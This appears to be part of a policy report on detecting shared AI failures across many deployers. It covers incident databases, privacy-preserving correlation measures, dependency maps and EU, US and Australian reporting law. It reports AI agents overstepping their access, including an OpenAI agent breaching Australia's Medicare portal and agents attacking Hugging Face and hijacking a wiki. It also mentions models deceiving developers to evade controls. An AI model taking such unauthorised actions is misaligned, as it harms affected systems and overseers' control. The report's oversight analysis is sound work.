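Outsiders mostly have to trust what companies publish. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the researcher Anka Reuel says that no independent source can corroborate companies' usage reports. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups each use Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. The groups chose to ask how people work with AI, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them, so the pilot did not test whether outsiders could find shared failures. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run. A badly worded question could also lead Clio to sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody could read the originals to check.

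Several other developers have similar tools, but grouping conversations does not guarantee privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical details from artificial conversations in their own copy of Clio.

Business customers also want developers to keep less of their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that stores this data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic still wants to detect misuse, partly because criminals using a customer's stolen credentials are hard to spot unless someone monitors traffic. Comparing failures across customers will presumably be harder if each customer's conversations are stored separately.

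### Records of the same person

The best evidence of systemic rejection came from pymetrics because that one vendor held results from 156 employers. If each employer had built its own screening tool on the same base model, investigators would have had to collect records from all of them and match applicants across those records.

Records from only some employers would leave large gaps. If a tenth of employers shared their records, the data would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including all five decisions about someone who applied to five employers at random. If half of employers shared theirs, the chance would be about 3%.

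The same method could reveal whether AI tools at several hospitals had missed the same patient's illness, but *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that separate data systems may limit monitoring across organisations. Many health products lack even a plan for monitoring them individually. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a surveillance plan.

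Matching records also creates a privacy risk. Replacing names with codes helps, but a list of the jobs someone applied for, with dates, may be enough to identify them. Researchers could instead ask people to volunteer their own records. They would then not need employers' permission, but people who had been rejected everywhere might be more likely to take part, which would exaggerate how often this happens.

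The data may exist without anyone analysing them. The study of pymetrics appeared more than three years after the last application it covered.

### Measuring correlation from totals

A regulator that only wants to know whether people's outcomes move together, not which people are affected, may not need individual records. Kohli shows how to use daily totals to measure the correlation between AI-managed investors' trades.

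Each investment platform first rescales each client's daily net trade so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let $S$ be the total of these figures for all $N$ clients on one day. If $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two clients' trades, the average value of $S^2$ is

$$N+N(N-1)\bar\rho$$

Suppose $S$ is the number of clients who buy minus the number who sell. If 1,000 clients trade independently, most purchases and sales cancel out, and $S^2$ averages 1,000. If they all trade identically, it averages one million. An average of 300,700 means that the correlation between clients' trades is 0.3.

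The platforms can combine their totals with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the overall sum. They also add random noise to hide whether any particular client is in the data. The regulator knows the noise's average size, so it can subtract the noise's effect from $S^2$.

Kohli tested this on simulated trades over 1,260 days, or about five years. At the strictest privacy setting, the median error in the estimated number of independent investors was 0.2% with 100,000 clients and 0.002% with ten million. The noise matters less in a larger group because the correlated part of $S^2$ grows roughly with the square of the number of clients, while the noise stays the same size. With only 50 deployers, the noise needed to hide any one of them would probably obscure the correlated part.

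These small errors come from the noise added to protect privacy, but the estimate also varies by chance. With $T$ days of data, Kohli's formula gives a relative standard error of about $\sqrt{2/T}$ even without added noise. That is 4% after five years but 18% after three months. The method is therefore better for tracking a gradual rise in correlation than for spotting a sudden fault.

Correlation between AI agents' trades cannot identify the model responsible for a shared failure, and platforms could measure it only if they knew which trades came from agents. It is also a poor warning of a market-wide sell-off. Across Kohli's simulated economies, it explained only about 1% of the variation in later falls, far less than an index based on total trading and prices.

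### Asking many products the same questions

Outsiders can look for shared errors without private data by sending the same questions to many products. Churilov used much the same method to find the package names that five models all invented. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls for regular tests of correlation across groups of models. Knowing who developed each model would not be a good substitute for these tests, because in the paper's trading tests, sharing a developer did not predict which models would make correlated trades that do not correct prices.

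The choice of products and questions affects the result. Jo and colleagues recommend including a varied set of both, deciding which kinds of agreement to treat as expected, and checking whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable baselines. When they looked more closely at the Hugging Face leaderboard, they found two clusters of models. The clusters matched the models' origins, such as who had contributed them, better than their strengths in different subjects. They concluded that some monoculture was present.

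Repeating the same questions every week would help testers tell a new fault from ordinary difficulty, because a question that was hard last week should be about as hard this week. If 30 of 50 products suddenly start giving the same new wrong answer, one likely explanation is a faulty update to a model they share. Another is that all 30 search the web and have found the same misleading page. The testers would also need to ask each question several times, since a model's answers vary.

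This method works only for products that outsiders can use, so it would miss a bank's internal fraud checks and most CV screening. A deployer that recognised the test questions could also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

### What incident databases miss

Public databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD's monitor counted 435 in one month at the start of 2026. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that the two probably rely on many of the same news stories, so a rise in both is not independent confirmation of a trend.

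The counts also depend on where editors look. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 148 entries, and about a tenth of them concerned Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explained in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of AI-made election videos had prompted a search through older local coverage. Software that looked only for unusual clusters could have mistaken one editor's research for a wave of new incidents. An earlier roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026) describes similar searches in Balkan news sources.

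Incidents can be added to the database long after they happen. One entry in Atherton's list concerns Kalibrate, a fuel-pricing company whose service allegedly helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices. The incident is dated June 2022, but the entry was added four years later.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes using methods from disease surveillance. If only a quarter of a month's incidents usually reach the database by the end of that month, ten entries suggest about 40 incidents. Dividing the number of incidents by an estimate of use helps to show whether a product is more dangerous or just more popular, and internet search data help to show whether public attention has merely increased reporting.

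These corrections can't identify a model that the incident data doesn't name. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked 1,901 incidents to the companies that provided and deployed the AI systems, but its main analysis left out the makers of the underlying base models. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children without recording the provider or deployer. No one could tell from such data whether ten failures at ten companies involved the same base model.

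Public incident databases lack activity logs and technical details, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Developers may have this information but have little incentive to share it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds no consensus on how much technical detail reports should contain, and considers it an open question how they should describe several interacting systems. Incomplete reports make even severity hard to judge. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents and reached only "fair" agreement on how serious the harm was.

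Slow harms may never enter a database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a distinct event to report. The same is true when writing gradually becomes more uniform.

Atherton's list includes allegations of harm that may involve many deployers, such as those about Kalibrate and a claim that the vendor Eightfold secretly scored job applicants for employers. But these allegations were public before they were added to the list. There seems to be no published case of an incident database revealing a shared model failure before anyone else had noticed it.

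Developers with full access to their own logs can also be slow to detect failures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two incidents involving its agents that it classed as critical. Outsiders sometimes find evidence that developers have not published. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes how the research organisation Transluce used public traces to date the earliest known activity of misbehaving agents to March 2026, and possibly November 2025, instead of May 2026.

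### Mapping who depends on what

A record of which products use which model would let investigators group incidents by base model and warn the affected deployers about a fault. For financial firms, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* recommends an inventory of each agent's base model, standing instructions, tools and document collections, with a version number for each. The extra detail is useful because two deployers with different models can receive the same false information from a shared document collection.

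One firm can compile such an inventory for itself, but a map of the whole market would need information from many firms. A developer may not know which products its customers supply to others. Companies may also treat the names of their suppliers as trade secrets, and a published map would help attackers choose targets. A regulator could keep the map confidential and release only totals, such as the number of hospitals that use a particular version.

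Even an accurate map of models would not show errors that unrelated models share or hidden links between suppliers, like the probable one behind September's outages. The map is therefore most useful alongside failure reports and tests that put the same questions to different models.

Downloaded models are the hardest to map because their developers have no central record of use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes partial remedies: developers can put a hidden fingerprint in the weights to help trace adapted versions, monitor versions published online, and look for similar misuse of hosted models. But fingerprints are harder to preserve once others control the weights, and none of these methods reveals everything people do with private copies. Common test questions can still help with public products that run on downloaded models, since testers don't need the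 developer's cooperation.

### After the alarm

Once the evidence points to a particular model, a developer that hosts it can restore an earlier version for everyone. If deployers have downloaded copies, the developer must rely on them to replace those copies. In the meantime, deployers can switch to another model or have people check decisions, as long as the substitute has enough capacity and does not share the fault.

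In financial markets, the response could be automatic. In further simulations, Kohli's cap on heavy trading by AI agents reduced the worst falls by 41% when it used exact totals. With ten million clients, it worked equally well using totals with noise added for privacy. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the reduction was only 24%, and the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days.

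A false alarm can disrupt other kinds of product too, since withdrawing a hosted model takes it away from every deployer. It may be better to warn deployers first and withdraw the model only if the possible harm is severe or further checks confirm the fault.

Late detection does more damage when harm accumulates quickly. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployers that together make 5,000 wrong decisions a day, finding the fault after a week instead of 90 days would prevent 415,000 wrong decisions. Deployers could still correct some of the 35,000 made in the first week. For example, a bank can reconsider a loan, and a screening vendor can run a corrected model on stored applications.

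Other harms are much harder to undo. An employer that has filled a job is unlikely to dismiss the new employee after learning that the software wrongly rejected someone else. Replacing a malicious software package does not recover the data it stole, and correcting a prescription checker cannot help a patient who has died from a drug combination it missed.

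## What the law requires companies to report after release

Companies have little commercial reason to pool the data that would reveal a shared failure, so they may do it only if the law requires it. Most existing laws instead require a single company to report a single serious event. The EU's AI Act and banking rules come closest to revealing harms that no single deployer can see, but neither does so fully.

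### How the AI Act measures reach

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it defines partly by how widely a model is used. A systemic risk is specific to the most capable models, can spread through the products built on them, and significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, rights or society.

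The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The number of business users counts towards this decision. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

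Exceeding 10,000 registered business users does not lead to automatic designation. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment that also considers factors such as training data, autonomy and access to tools. The user count is also a crude guide to correlated failure. A model that 12,000 firms use to polish emails would exceed the threshold, but one that reads scans for 800 hospitals would not. Nobody has to register to run downloaded weights, so a popular open model could have few registered users. The leading models presumably all exceed the computing threshold, so the number of business users will rarely affect a model's legal status.

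### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The Act distinguishes two kinds of deployer, vendors and users. A vendor sells an AI product, such as a CV-screening tool built on another company's base model, under its own name. A user, such as an employer, applies that product. An employer that builds its own tool can be both. The strictest rules for vendors and users cover "high-risk" products, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary writing assistants or trading models.

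| Duty | Who has it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks and report serious incidents | Developers of models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025 and enforceable since August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Give vendors information about the model | Developers, with exceptions for some open-source models | Same dates |
| Monitor a high-risk product after release and report serious incidents | Vendors | In practice, starts in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
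| Monitor a high-risk product in use and tell the vendor and the authorities about serious incidents | Users | Same start dates as for vendors |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Its wording leaves unclear when incident reporting starts. The regulation does not mention Article 73, which covers that reporting, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* still gives August 2026 as the start date. But the regulation delays the rules that determine which products are high-risk, so vendors have nothing to report on yet. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also gives the later dates for reporting in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

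Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk product already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore use a screening tool released in November 2027 for years without the vendor having to monitor it. Products intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

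### What the reports would reveal

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have criticised many of these terms as vague, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A vendor normally has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

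Suppose 20 employers use 20 different tools built on the same base model, and all 20 reject the same qualified applicant. Unless the rejections were discriminatory, none would be a serious incident, so no company would have to report them. The two-day deadline also applies to a "widespread infringement", but that term covers breaches of the law that harm people in several countries, not a pattern of lawful decisions by unconnected companies.

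Reporting is more useful when each deployer's harm is serious by itself. National authorities must immediately send the Commission every serious incident report they receive. If water companies in three countries each reported a disruption, the Commission could notice that their products used the same base model, as long as the reports named it. But for medical devices, and for vendors that already report under equivalent EU laws, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so regulators of banks, medical devices and AI could each hold a few reports about the same model.

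The monitoring duty could reveal more than incident reports do. A vendor will have to collect data on how its product performs throughout its life, including data from users where relevant. A vendor like pymetrics would have the records to count cases of systemic rejection, although the Act does not specifically require that count. An employer that built its own tool would monitor only its own use of it.

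Two of the July 2026 amendments affect comparisons across companies. One removed the Commission's power to impose a single format for monitoring plans, and the Commission will instead publish a voluntary template by September 2027. Vendors can therefore adapt their plans to their own organisations, but the results will be harder to compare. The other amendment lets vendors and users process sensitive data, such as race, to detect bias, provided no other party gets access to the data. This condition protects applicants, but a study that links such data across employers cannot rely on this provision.

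### The Code of Practice and what developers declare

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Under the Code's ninth commitment, developers of models with systemic risk track, document and report serious incidents throughout the model's life and take corrective action, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Deadlines for a first report range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for most other harms. The Code also calls for monitoring models after release, for example by collecting users' feedback and giving outside evaluators access.

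The Code recognises that a risk can grow with a model's reach, but it requires every signatory to examine only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer would examine systemic rejection only if it identified that risk itself. The Act also does not require most deployers to tell the developer when the base model fails. Its documentation rules mainly cover information that developers must give to vendors.

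The Commission's AI Office can demand information and access to models, require corrections and, in serious cases, ask a developer to withdraw a model (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The office prefers to start with technical discussions. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

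In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and where these had affected the EU, which suggests it did not have a full count. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter with a related criticism that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs staff who can check those declarations. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, warns that the Act may not cover similar incidents in future.

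The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a dedicated channel for vendors to complain about developers. If 30 vendors complained about the same model, the AI Office would see the pattern. But the channel is for alleged breaches of the Act, and a model can fail in 30 products without its developer breaking any law.

### California and New York

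California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
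- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model's help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers similar incidents and gives developers 72 hours to report them. Fast reporting would help if copies of a model began to misbehave together. But both laws set thresholds too high to cover the pymetrics rejections, the September outages or the growing similarity of people's writing. They also put the duty to report on developers, who may never learn what happened in a deployer's product.

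New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, regulates the kind of hiring software that pymetrics sells. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, but the law sets no minimum ratio. City rules let auditors combine several employers' data, which can hide gaps in individual positions, as it did with pymetrics. The audit also would not detect systemic rejection, because it only compares groups.

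### Registers of banks' suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services and report it to their supervisors. The definition of these services, reproduced by Springlex (2024), covers digital and data services supplied on an ongoing basis, which should include hosted access to a base model.

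Supervisors can combine banks' supplier registers with those of other firms to count how many depend on one supplier, which no bank could do alone. They use this information to decide which suppliers need direct oversight. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon may record only Amazon, because it has to list subcontractors only for services that support critical or important functions. The bank also doesn't have to record which version of the model it uses.

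DORA separately requires firms to report major technology incidents and to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of them. Supervisors could match these notices with the registers to trace an outage to a common supplier. This would not detect a base model that gave many banks the same poor advice, because there would be no apparent failure to report.

### The 83 days before Australia got a warning

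An OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards, so this was not a failure shared by many deployers, but it does show how slowly a warning can travel. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament:

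| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, whose task is to research medical spending, retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
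| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also dates the breach to June. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) gives 18 July, but the released documents are better evidence.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell the government. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the warning two weeks earlier. But a deadline that starts when a company learns of a breach would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find it. The EU and state laws might not have required a report, since nobody was hurt and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

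In September OpenAI announced a framework for investigating and disclosing its models' misbehaviour. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Voluntary publication can reveal incidents that fall below legal thresholds, but the company decides what to include. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI had earlier confirmed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, but only after Reuters reported it. The 19 cases concern OpenAI's own agents, so they show little about failures in products that other companies build on its models.

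### Should the duties go further?

The best argument for wider reporting duties is that small problems become visible only in combined figures. Suppose 1,000 deployers each make 200 decisions a month and normally find two errors. A bad update to their shared model doubles the rate, so a typical deployer now finds four. Even without the update, it would find four or more in about one month in seven, so it has little reason to worry. A regulator that received everyone's totals would see about 4,000 errors instead of 2,000, which chance could not plausibly explain if the deployers' errors are normally independent.

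Each deployer could send the regulator one line a month with the model's version, the number of decisions and the number of errors it found, rather than a report on every error. This would still be hardest for small firms, which may not record errors consistently or know which version they use. Firms that check more carefully would also report more errors, so the regulator would learn more from a sudden change in the figures than from comparing firms.

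Companies also reasonably object that reporting could expose confidential information, though a regulator could publish only totals, as it could with a map of who depends on which model. The risk of over-reporting is greatest when the definition of an incident is vague and the fine for not reporting one is large, because cautious lawyers will then report everything. If 1,000 deployers each reported ten trivial incidents a month, officials would have 120,000 reports a year to read and could easily miss the few that mattered.

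Penalties can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, and the Australian government then began to examine whether the company could face criminal charges. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by punishing concealment more severely than the incident, or by requiring regular searches. In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would make regulators less dependent on what developers choose to look for.

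The easiest improvement would be to require existing incident reports to name the base model and its version. Regulators could then group reports from different vendors by model without collecting new personal data. Systemic rejection would still be hidden, because none of these laws requires employers to combine their records on the same applicant.
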